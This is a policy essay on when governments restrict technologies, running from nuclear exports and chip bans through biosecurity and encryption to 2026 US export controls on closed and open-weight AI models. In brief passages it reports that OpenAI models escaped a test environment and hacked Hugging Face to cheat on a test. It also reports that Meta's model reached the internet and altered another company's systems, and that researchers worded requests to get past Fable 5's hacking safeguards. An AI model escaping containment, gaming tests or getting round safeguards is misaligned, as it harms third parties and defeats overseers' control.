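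Governments changed course eight times in these histories, counting both restrictions and releases. Only one change, the 2014 funding pause, followed accidents. The advice to withhold the bird flu manuscripts and the decision to release them both depended on what the manuscripts contained. Politics set off the encryption release, the action against Ant and the 2025 suspension of virus research. Beijing retreated in 2022 after share prices fell, and the 2014 pause ended when officials finished the procedure they had promised.

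No rival product triggered any of the eight reversals, although foreign encryption had made the American controls harder to defend. For every restriction, officials used existing powers or relied on voluntary compliance.

### Nuclear exports after India's test

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, a programme that became known as Atoms for Peace. Congress changed the law the next year, and the United States then supplied reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. Exporters still needed licences and buyers had to promise peaceful use, so this was state promotion rather than full openness.

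On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The device's plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion.

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days, but the United States took much longer. France was negotiating to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium, and West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil both plutonium and uranium enrichment technology. If the United States had tightened its rules alone, buyers could have gone to these competitors. Seven supplier countries therefore began meeting in London in 1975, and their group published common guidelines in January 1978. President Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act that March. The Act required countries without nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear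 facilities to international inspection, including those the United States had not supplied, before they could buy American reactors or fuel.

The Act came almost four years after the test, outside Birkland's two-year window. The French and German sales probably mattered as much as the explosion, since they showed that other countries could soon follow India. Governments also made exceptions to the new rule under pressure. In 1980 Carter approved fuel for an Indian power station after the nuclear regulator had refused, and the Senate let the shipment go ahead by two votes. In 2008 the suppliers' group exempted India from its main condition.

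### A chip ban that lasted three months

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, designed the H20 to stay below the limits. According to a filing by Nvidia (2025), the government told the company on 9 April 2025 that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later, it said the requirement would last indefinitely. In its results for that quarter, Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments, and forecast that it would lose about $8 billion in H20 sales the following quarter.

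The most likely trigger was the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a powerful chatbot in January. *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips* (Kurtenbach, 2025) reports that the release renewed American concern about what China could do with such chips. However, no official document ties the ban to DeepSeek, and Washington had already closed similar gaps in its chip rules in 2023.

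On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave two reasons the next day. The first was a trade deal involving rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. China dominates the supply and had been holding back exports. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," Lutnick said (*Exports of Nvidia H20 GPUs to China Tied to Rare-Earth Shipments*, 2025). The second was that he wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology (Rabello, *Lutnick*, 2025). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied against the ban and met President Trump days before the announcement.

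The magnets probably explain the timing best. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that Washington dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software in the same month, after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports. Lutnick's other argument was already available when the government imposed the ban in April. Critics also rejected it, including the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), which argued that a ban would have a real effect because Chinese competitors could not match the scale of Nvidia's production.

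The release did not produce stable trade. In August the Commerce Department approved H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds, and China then raised security concerns about the chip. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200, and a rule the next month allowed officials to approve exports case by case. The government collects 25% through an import tariff, which it can charge because the chips must pass through the United States for testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) raises serious doubts about whether this is legal, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees connected with licences. But chip companies have little reason to sue, because winning could lose them their licences.

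By November 2026 the obstacle to sales was the Chinese government, which wants to depend less on American technology. About 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because China had withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of this family of chips to China in the previous quarter, but said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them. Meanwhile, the US Bureau of Industry and Security had also announced limits on using such chips remotely through data centres in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

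### Four shocks in biology

In early 2001 Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra published the results of an experiment that had gone wrong. While trying to make a virus that would sterilise mice, they had given mousepox a gene for a protein that affects the immune system. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox and many that had been vaccinated. Smallpox is closely related to mousepox, so readers worried that someone could use the same method to defeat the human vaccine. The researchers had hesitated to publish, but no government tried to stop them, and no official body in Australia or the United States was responsible for reviewing such papers.

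That autumn someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. A law of June 2002 required every laboratory that held certain dangerous pathogens to register and submit its staff to security checks. But Congress did not limit which experiments scientists could do or what they could publish, and it greatly increased spending on biodefence research because officials wanted new vaccines and treatments. In November 2001 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had already reaffirmed a 1985 presidential directive that basic research should stay unrestricted unless the government classified it.

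In July 2002 Eckard Wimmer's group at Stony Brook University announced in *Science* that it had built infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, using DNA ordered by mail. The Pentagon had paid for the work. Representative Dave Weldon introduced a resolution that criticised the journal and asked the executive branch to review the research it funded more closely, but the House never adopted it. Scientists preferred to regulate themselves. In February 2003 a group of journal editors said they would occasionally change or reject a paper on security grounds. Later that year a National Research Council committee under the biologist Gerald Fink proposed reviews for seven kinds of experiment and a national advisory board. The government created the board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, in 2004.

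The board's first major test came in 2005, when government scientists and their colleagues reconstructed the influenza virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918. The health secretary asked the board to review the papers shortly before publication. Members voted unanimously to publish, asking only for added text on the benefits to public health. In the *New York Times*, the technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy called the published genome a recipe for destruction. That October the health department added the virus to the list of pathogens that laboratories must register.

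Six years later the same board advised *Science* to withhold the details of a paper on H5N1 flu. One difference was that people had some immunity to relatives of the 1918 virus, and existing drugs worked against it, whereas hardly anyone had immunity to H5N1. The board had also spent those years developing a policy on dual-use research.

The shocks of 2001 and 2002 led to the board that officials turned to in 2011, though they did not stop any publication.

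### Encryption after 2001 and after San Bernardino

Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called on the Senate floor for a worldwide ban on encryption products without a back door for government surveillance. *Escrow* (Fisher, 2001) described the plan as requiring users to give a copy of their private keys to the government or a trusted third party. The Clipper chip had relied on the same arrangement, but its use was voluntary. A House committee had already approved a ban on products without back doors in 1997, as Declan McCullagh's *Congress Mulls Stiff Crypto Laws* recalled.

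Opponents of the proposal were as prepared as its supporters. Representative Goodlatte, the sponsor of the SAFE Act, began building resistance in the Senate and argued that encryption protected power stations, the stock exchange and government communications. The trade group CCIA (2001) said that restrictions would do little against terrorism and would create new security risks. *Cryptography Policy*, by the privacy organisation EPIC, lists newspaper reports in which experts doubted that anyone could limit encryption at all. By 16 October, Gregg had "no intention" of introducing a bill (McCullagh, 2001, *Sen. Gregg changes his mind, won't introduce anti-encryption bill*). Ten days later the president signed the Patriot Act, which greatly widened surveillance powers but did not require back doors.

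The idea returned after December 2015, when two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI could not open an iPhone one of them had used, so in February 2016 the Justice Department persuaded a judge to order Apple to write software to help unlock it. Apple refused, arguing that only Congress could authorise such a demand. Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, who led the Intelligence Committee, drafted a bill to make companies hand over readable data when a court ordered it.

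The court case ended without a ruling when the FBI found another way into the phone. Fortune's *Here's Where The Push for Encryption Law Is* (2016) reports that investigators later admitted privately that the phone had contained nothing of value. The bill died because its likely supporters were divided. The FBI and the Justice Department wanted it, but the president's technology advisers and the Commerce and State departments did not, and officials were reluctant to fight the technology industry in an election year. Fortune (2016) had reported in April that the White House had commented on the bill's text but would say little in public.

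The intelligence agencies were ambivalent too, partly because they feared that a new law would interfere with their own work on encryption. Senator Lindsey Graham withdrew his support after intelligence officials briefed him on the possible damage to national security. Senator Ron Wyden promised to filibuster the bill. Burr and Feinstein tried to revive it that September (Whittaker, 2016, *Senators want to revive 'dead' anti-encryption bill, leak shows*), but Congress never passed it.

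### Britain's order to Apple

The British government did get a restriction by using the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which lets the home secretary give a company a "technical capability notice" requiring it to keep the ability to hand over users' data. The government secretly gave Apple such a notice about Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a customer's cloud storage on the customer's own devices, so that Apple cannot read the files. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain in February 2025.

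Apple challenged the demand at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases, and Trump compared it to something one hears about China. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office issued a new order in September, this time for British users' data only. Two senior British figures told the newspaper that the Americans were no longer pressing Britain to withdraw the order.

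Apple's first claim lapsed when circumstances changed, and the company brought another in July 2026. On 19 November the tribunal's judges ruled on whether the government could keep refusing to confirm that the notice existed (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). They confirmed that it exists (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*) but have not decided whether it is lawful. The parties expect Apple's claim to be heard in full in the first half of 2027, along with a related claim by the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty. The government maintains that the notice only requires Apple to preserve its ability to help the police.

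British customers still lack the feature. No known attack or scandal prompted the notice, so a list of shocks would not include this restriction.

### Counting the shocks

The next table lists twelve shocks that could have led a government to restrict a technology. The middle column counts only restrictions on selling a technology or on funding or publishing research that began within two years of the shock.

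| Shock | Restriction within two years? | Later or lesser measure |
|---|---|---|
| India's nuclear test, May 1974 | No (United States) | Export law, March 1978 |
| Mousepox paper, early 2001 | No | None |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 (encryption) | No | None |
| Anthrax letters, autumn 2001 | No | Registration of laboratories, June 2002 |
| Synthetic poliovirus, July 2002 | No | Voluntary statement by journals, February 2003 |
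| 1918 influenza papers, October 2005 | No | Registration of the virus, October 2005 |
| Bird flu manuscripts, autumn 2011 | Yes, December 2011 | |
| Laboratory accidents, summer 2014 | Yes, October 2014 | |
| San Bernardino, December 2015 (encryption) | No | None |
| COVID-19 outbreak, late 2019 (virus research) | No | US law, December 2022 |
| Jack Ma's speech, October 2020 | Yes, November 2020 | |
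| DeepSeek's chatbot, January 2025 | Yes, April 2025 | |

Four of the twelve shocks led to restriction within two years, but small changes to the counting rules alter that number considerably. If the registration requirements of 2002 and 2005 count as restrictions, it rises to six. If the two-year limit is also dropped, India's test and the pandemic bring it to eight.

The choice of shocks matters just as much. Ma's speech and DeepSeek's chatbot are in the table only because something followed them. Nobody keeps a record of the provocative speeches that Chinese regulators ignored, or of the foreign products that only briefly alarmed Washington. Without the speech and the chatbot, the count is two in ten. Historians of biosecurity remember the biology shocks for the debates they caused, and a full list of worrying papers would contain many more that nobody in government noticed. The true share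 is therefore probably lower than a third.

Three of the twelve cases, the mousepox paper, the anthrax letters and the poliovirus synthesis, fed a single American debate between 2001 and 2003. Counting them as three independent failures to trigger a reversal exaggerates the evidence that shocks seldom matter.

### What separated the two groups

Quick restrictions were most consistently associated with officials having an instrument they could use without new legislation. All four quick restrictions had one, as did the British notice, while Gregg, Burr and Feinstein needed a vote in Congress. But this condition separates the biology cases poorly, because governments could have cut off money after any of them. If cutting off money counts as such an instrument, ten of the twelve shocks met the condition. Had four restrictions fallen on the twelve shocks at random, all four would have landed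 among those ten 42% of the time. A stricter definition requires a rule or review body already set up for that kind of decision. Seven shocks meet it, and the chance falls to 7%, but that result depends on judgments made after the outcomes were known.

Where a single person or body could decide, there was mostly also an instrument available, since executive powers need fewer people's consent. A single decider can both impose and lift restrictions faster. The Trump administration imposed the H20 ban and abandoned it in just over three months, while the nuclear export law took Congress and a group of allied governments years. The bird flu papers are the exception, because that restriction was also short but depended on an advisory board, a funding agency and two journals agreeing.

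Strong domestic beneficiaries of openness blocked restrictions that needed votes, as with encryption, but failed to prevent those that didn't. Nvidia was among the most valuable companies in the world in April 2025, and Alibaba was one of China's largest, yet neither prevented restriction. They did influence how long the restrictions lasted, though other pressures also played a part.

The presence of foreign suppliers was the factor that least distinguished the shocks that set off reversals from those that changed nothing. American officials paused virus research even though a Dutch laboratory had done half the work that worried them, and they restricted nuclear exports while France and West Germany were still competing for customers. In the nuclear case, foreign competition delayed the restriction and forced Washington to negotiate. By demanding a worldwide ban, Gregg implicitly admitted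 that an American one would not be enough.

A fifth condition, whether the government needed the technology itself, fits the cases as well as any of the other four. After the anthrax letters, officials wanted more research on pathogens, and in 2016 the intelligence agencies wanted strong encryption for their own purposes. The US government had little immediate use for the virus experiments it paused in 2014, and the Chinese government had little for Ant's loans. This explanation was also devised after the outcomes were known, and with twelve shocks and five candidate conditions, some such pattern was almost certain to appear. The cases are also mostly American, and the conditions overlap so much that no two cases differ in only one of them.

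## US policy on open-weight models, 2023 to December 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off foreign access to two closed AI models, meaning models whose weights the developer does not release. Officials had also considered several ways to restrict open-weight models but shelved one proposal after another.

### The policy before 2026

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, left open whether the government should restrict open-weight models. It told the Commerce Department to study the question for "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that someone could use to cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The task went to the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA).

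In the resulting NTIA report, the chapter *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* compares restriction with monitoring the risks and with accepting or promoting openness. A restriction could be a ban on publishing weights, an export control, or a staged release in which access widens as the developer learns more about the dangers. Supporters of restriction hoped to keep biological weapons out of reach and to stop rival states from building on American models. But investment and talent might move to more permissive countries, and the risks would remain if other countries kept publishing capable models. Some commenters also argued that the Constitution protects the publication of weights as speech, citing court rulings on source code such as Bernstein's.

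In July 2024 NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks of open-weight models but not to restrict the weights for the time being. It proposed that agencies hire specialists, test models and work out what evidence would justify a restriction.

The first American control on model weights came in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world and required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it did not restrict open weights. The threshold for closed models was to rise as open models improved, because there is little point in controlling a model that is weaker than one anyone can download. This test was similar to foreign availability, which Clinton had dismissed as a consideration for encryption in 1996.

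The new administration abandoned both measures. Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". It promised a replacement, but the law firm Jenner & Block wrote in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* that its form and timing were unclear.

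In July 2025 the White House went further and favoured open models outright in *America's AI Action Plan*. The administration argued that open models had strategic value because they could become worldwide standards in business and research. It left developers to choose between open and closed release, and wanted to make computing power easier for start-ups and academics to obtain.

### Mythos and the executive order of June 2026

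In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic itself chose to limit access to a small group of organisations, under Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems first.

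The announcement led the White House to draft an executive order on the most capable models. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The draft gave the government 90 days to review a new model. The version Trump signed privately on 2 June cut this to 30, as the law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

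*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) deals mainly with cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing AI models.

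The Congressional Research Service saw a weakness in this arrangement because a developer could decline to take part. The administration dealt with this in practice within ten days.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked requests related to hacking or dangerous biology. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners. Late on Friday 12 June the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either version, Fortune (2026) reported. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

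Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 identified a number of software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. If this is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get by downloading an open-weight model.

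Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the danger, and the government has not published the order or its evidence. But the company named the models it had tested, so others could check the comparison. It also reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre considered Fable 5's safeguards extremely strong before and after the company's June changes.

The legal basis was probably a 2018 law that allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs an export licence, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department had often used such letters for chips bound for China, but it had never before applied one to every foreigner, for a product that had needed no licence the week before.

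The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June officials let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June they lifted the restrictions on both models. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of attempts, but also refused more harmless programming requests than before. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter made the release conditional on commitments of this kind, according to the German broadcaster DW, which cited Reuters. Lutnick wrote publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 1 July).

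In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute that then went to court. Just Security reported speculation that the June order came from the same grudge, since nobody had explained why it affected only Anthropic's models. This became less plausible two weeks later, when the administration turned its attention to Anthropic's main competitor.

### GPT-5.6 and the argument over licensing

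On 26 June OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available only to a small group of partners. It said it did so at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, in Hürriyet Daily News, goes further and describes OpenAI as letting the government approve every customer. According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), OpenAI called the arrangement the best route to a wider release but did not want it to become normal practice. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

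Officials insisted that none of this amounted to licensing. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", but it also cites people familiar with the matter who said the opposite. One of them said that Gold Eagle, a new government clearing house for software vulnerabilities, would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models early.

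The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the voluntary scheme became effectively compulsory once the government had shown what it could do to Anthropic. The think tank is close to the Democratic Party and regards the administration as corrupt, but its inference about OpenAI does not depend on those views. OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose its newest product over a weekend, which gave it a strong reason to accept a request.

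For closed frontier models, the policy did reverse. Companies that had released models when they chose now sought the government's agreement first, even though the only binding restriction had lasted less than three weeks. The Amazon report triggered the reversal, and the episode fits the earlier pattern in which officials act quickly when they can use an existing power against a firm they can reach.

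Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that because the government had dismissed the risks, it had not prepared for the task or hired experts. He called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (quoted by PYMNTS). Two years earlier, NTIA had recommended building the capacity the government lacked.

### Kimi K3 and the threat to Chinese models

In mid-July Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, presented Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. In three independent rankings, the model came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, second on the Vals AI index and first in a website programming contest (Uren 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Moonshot conceded that it still trailed the best closed models. Even so, a model close to the American frontier would soon be free to download, while Washington was slowing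 the release of American models.

*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), an International Business Times article, summarises a 20 July Axios report on what the administration had considered doing about such models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had looked at putting several Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List. It had also circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain security powers against Chinese open models. Security agencies had discussed warning businesses about the risks. Another proposal was an executive order requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and pay if they were compromised.

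These had all stalled because officials worried about innovation objected. According to Axios, several of those officials had since left, and people concerned with national security had gained influence. The favoured plan was now to discourage Chinese models gradually through government purchasing rules, the threat of Entity List designation and publicity about security flaws. One source called this "slower and more durable" than a ban.

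The threats became public within days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for "large scale distillation against U.S. models". He said covert, industrial-scale distillation was unacceptable because it aimed to steal proprietary American technology.

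Distillation probably explains only part of Kimi K3's performance. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubted that distillation could account for it. His doubt is more credible than most because OpenAI would benefit if the public believed that Chinese rivals succeed by copying. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, also thought people overstated the effect of distillation and expected it to matter less as training methods changed. Neither denied that Moonshot had used distillation. If they are right, stopping it would slow Chinese developers but not remove the competition.

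An Entity List designation might also achieve little, since the list mainly controls what Americans send to a foreign company. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025. In July 2026 the American company Hugging Face, which hosts open models, still used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in. OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards could not distinguish its investigators from attackers. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

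Uren thought cases like this made an outright ban unwise. But on 24 July he also judged that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese companies to the Entity List, and he suspected that the period of frequent, highly capable open releases was ending.

### The open letter

On the same day, 77 organisations published a letter defending open-weight models, according to the trade site PPC Land. Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, links the letter to growing speculation that the administration would restrict open models.

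Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) first argues on economic grounds that open models let small companies and universities build on advanced AI without training a model or paying for the most powerful one each time, and that they keep customers from depending on a single supplier. The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as those the attackers use, and that outsiders can examine open models for flaws. They also argue that closed models concentrate risk in a few companies that could be breached.

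They distinguish ordinary distillation, which many developers rely on to improve their own models, from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which they propose to address through targeted legal and commercial measures. That position allowed action against Moonshot but not a rule against distillation itself.

On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as sharing a critical position on open weights. Sacks had accused the leading closed laboratories, without naming them, of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". But over the following weekend OpenAI and Google signed the letter, leaving Anthropic as the only one of the three that had not, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported.

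#### Anthropic and Nvidia

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026)). He argued that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would do little against hostile governments or criminals. He instead wanted stricter controls on chips for authoritarian governments, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026)).

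He rejected the letter's claim that openness favours defenders. In the post published by Anthropic, his main example was biology, where he wrote that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with materials that are easy to buy, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted testing before release to settle such questions.

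The two positions are closer than the quarrel suggested, since both sides opposed a ban and accepted action against illicit copying. They disagree most about compulsory testing. When officials objected to Fable 5, Anthropic added a filter and got the model back on sale. That remedy doesn't work for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can leave the filter out. A strict test could therefore keep the strongest open models from being released, which their supporters would regard as in effect a ban.

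Both companies also had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free alternatives put pressure on its prices. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run open models, develops such models itself, and would lose sales in China if Washington adopted Amodei's advice on chips. Either argument could still be right despite these interests. OpenAI's decision to sign the letter is harder to interpret, because OpenAI, like Anthropic, depends mainly on closed models and had less to gain from the letter than Nvidia did. It may have signed to avoid the criticism that Anthropic then received.

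A second statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on 28 July. The programmer Willison (2026) notes that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Evidently, some people at companies that had just signed a letter in favour of spreading AI were also concerned about how fast it was advancing.

### The August exemption

On 4 August the administration explained its testing framework to executives from the leading AI companies. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that developers would submit a model before release only if it was American, closed and state of the art in cybersecurity and hacking. American open-weight models were therefore exempt. People familiar with the plan expected it to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but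 said Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might escape it. They warned that companies and officials could disagree about what "state of the art" meant.

Submission remained voluntary, though executives told the newspaper that skipping the review would be risky if someone later raised safety concerns. In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, the Politico journalists Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) emphasised the exempt models' lower price. China's state news agency, Xinhua, drew on American media in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) and added that open-weight models exempt at first might still face review if their abilities improved sharply.

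Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association. He thinks the campaign was right to oppose the proposed restrictions on Chinese models but "overshot its mark" by also winning relief from safety testing (MacCarthy 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*).

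MacCarthy's best example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during security testing through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after putting the model on sale. It planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy saw no reason to exempt that version from the tests merely because users could download it.

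Officials could learn whether an open model is dangerous to release by testing what it can do with its safeguards removed. The usual objection to testing, that users can remove safeguards within minutes, applies only to tests of the safeguards themselves. MacCarthy answers the objection by arguing that people can strip protections from closed models too. This is weaker than his Meta example, because the owner of a closed model can detect the attempt and close the account.

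The administration has not made the framework public, so outsiders cannot check the exemption's wording. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who had seen it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.

On 20 August, the White House released a strategy listing 15 technologies critical to national security, including cryptocurrency but not open-weight AI, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). The White House science office had yet to deliver a separate plan for AI. The omission suggests that the 2025 Action Plan's enthusiasm for open-weight AI had not made it a priority for the whole government, though it does not imply a restriction, since the list covered technologies to protect and promote.

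### Autumn 2026

It is unclear how far plans to list Chinese model developers or keep their products out of government purchasing have advanced since July. Washington has acted more visibly to limit access to chips, including remote use through foreign data centres.

On 23 November the Bureau of Industry and Security filed a rule adding seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, the best known being Singapore-based Megaspeed. The rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users, but it does not state that any diversion took place (Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026)). Officials will normally refuse licences for exports to them. The Treasury takes part in such decisions only where appropriate, so Bessent's threat in July did not bind the committee that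 makes them.

This is close to what Amodei had asked for, though the administration had its own reasons for policing chips long before his post. It leaves existing open models alone and makes it harder for Chinese companies to train the next ones. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about where controls can work, since developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

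In June the Pentagon had put Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen open-weight models, and Baidu on a separate list of "Chinese military companies". Both rejected the label, and Chinese technology companies feared it would lead to tougher sanctions (Liu, 2026, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*).

### Why closed models came first

In 2026 the US government began its efforts to prevent AI misuse with closed models, even though open-weight models are harder to control. Practical reasons explain much of this choice.

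A closed model has an owner who can shut it down when the government orders it. Lutnick's Commerce Department sent a single letter to an American company, and both models went offline the same night. A similar letter about Kimi K3 would have had no obvious recipient, because Moonshot is Chinese and the model's weights were about to be on computers around the world. The prosecutors who investigated Phil Zimmermann over PGP in the 1990s faced much the same difficulty.

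The most dangerous capabilities also appeared in closed models first. Britain's AI Security Institute found in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, depending on the measure. The June order and the August framework both concerned hacking ability at the frontier, where all the models were closed. If that explains the exemption, it is temporary, and the line Xinhua reported about later review supports this reading. However, the institute had tested Chinese models from April, and Kimi K3 looked considerably more advanced.

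Open models also had more public support than Anthropic. By the end of July, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and scores of start-ups had signed the letter. Anthropic had few public defenders in June and was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. Business support cannot have been the only factor, since OpenAI had to delay GPT-5.6 despite its good relations with the White House. Its clearest effect was on timing. The August exemption came 11 days after the letter, when officials were still writing the rules and could respond to objections, but the June order had taken effect before anyone could object.

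Restricting closed models may also have made open ones more attractive. Hürriyet Daily News reported that Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music start-up, lost access to Fable 5 and called the episode "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. The paper also cites a fall in the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, from 55% to 33% between January and June. The restrictions began only in mid-June, so they cannot explain most of that decline, and lower prices probably mattered more.

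### Security, commerce or trade

Security concerns best explain the June restrictions. The administration acted against models known for their hacking ability, ten days after signing an order on that subject, and it relented after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same things suggests that officials overreacted or did not know what was already available, not that they had another aim.

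Concern about hacking does not explain the exemption for open models well. A government concerned only with hacking would at least want to test an American open-weight model before its release, since no one could correct a mistake afterwards. If the administration thought no American open model was yet powerful enough to matter, it had no need to exempt the whole category, because the threshold for hacking ability would already have left those models out.

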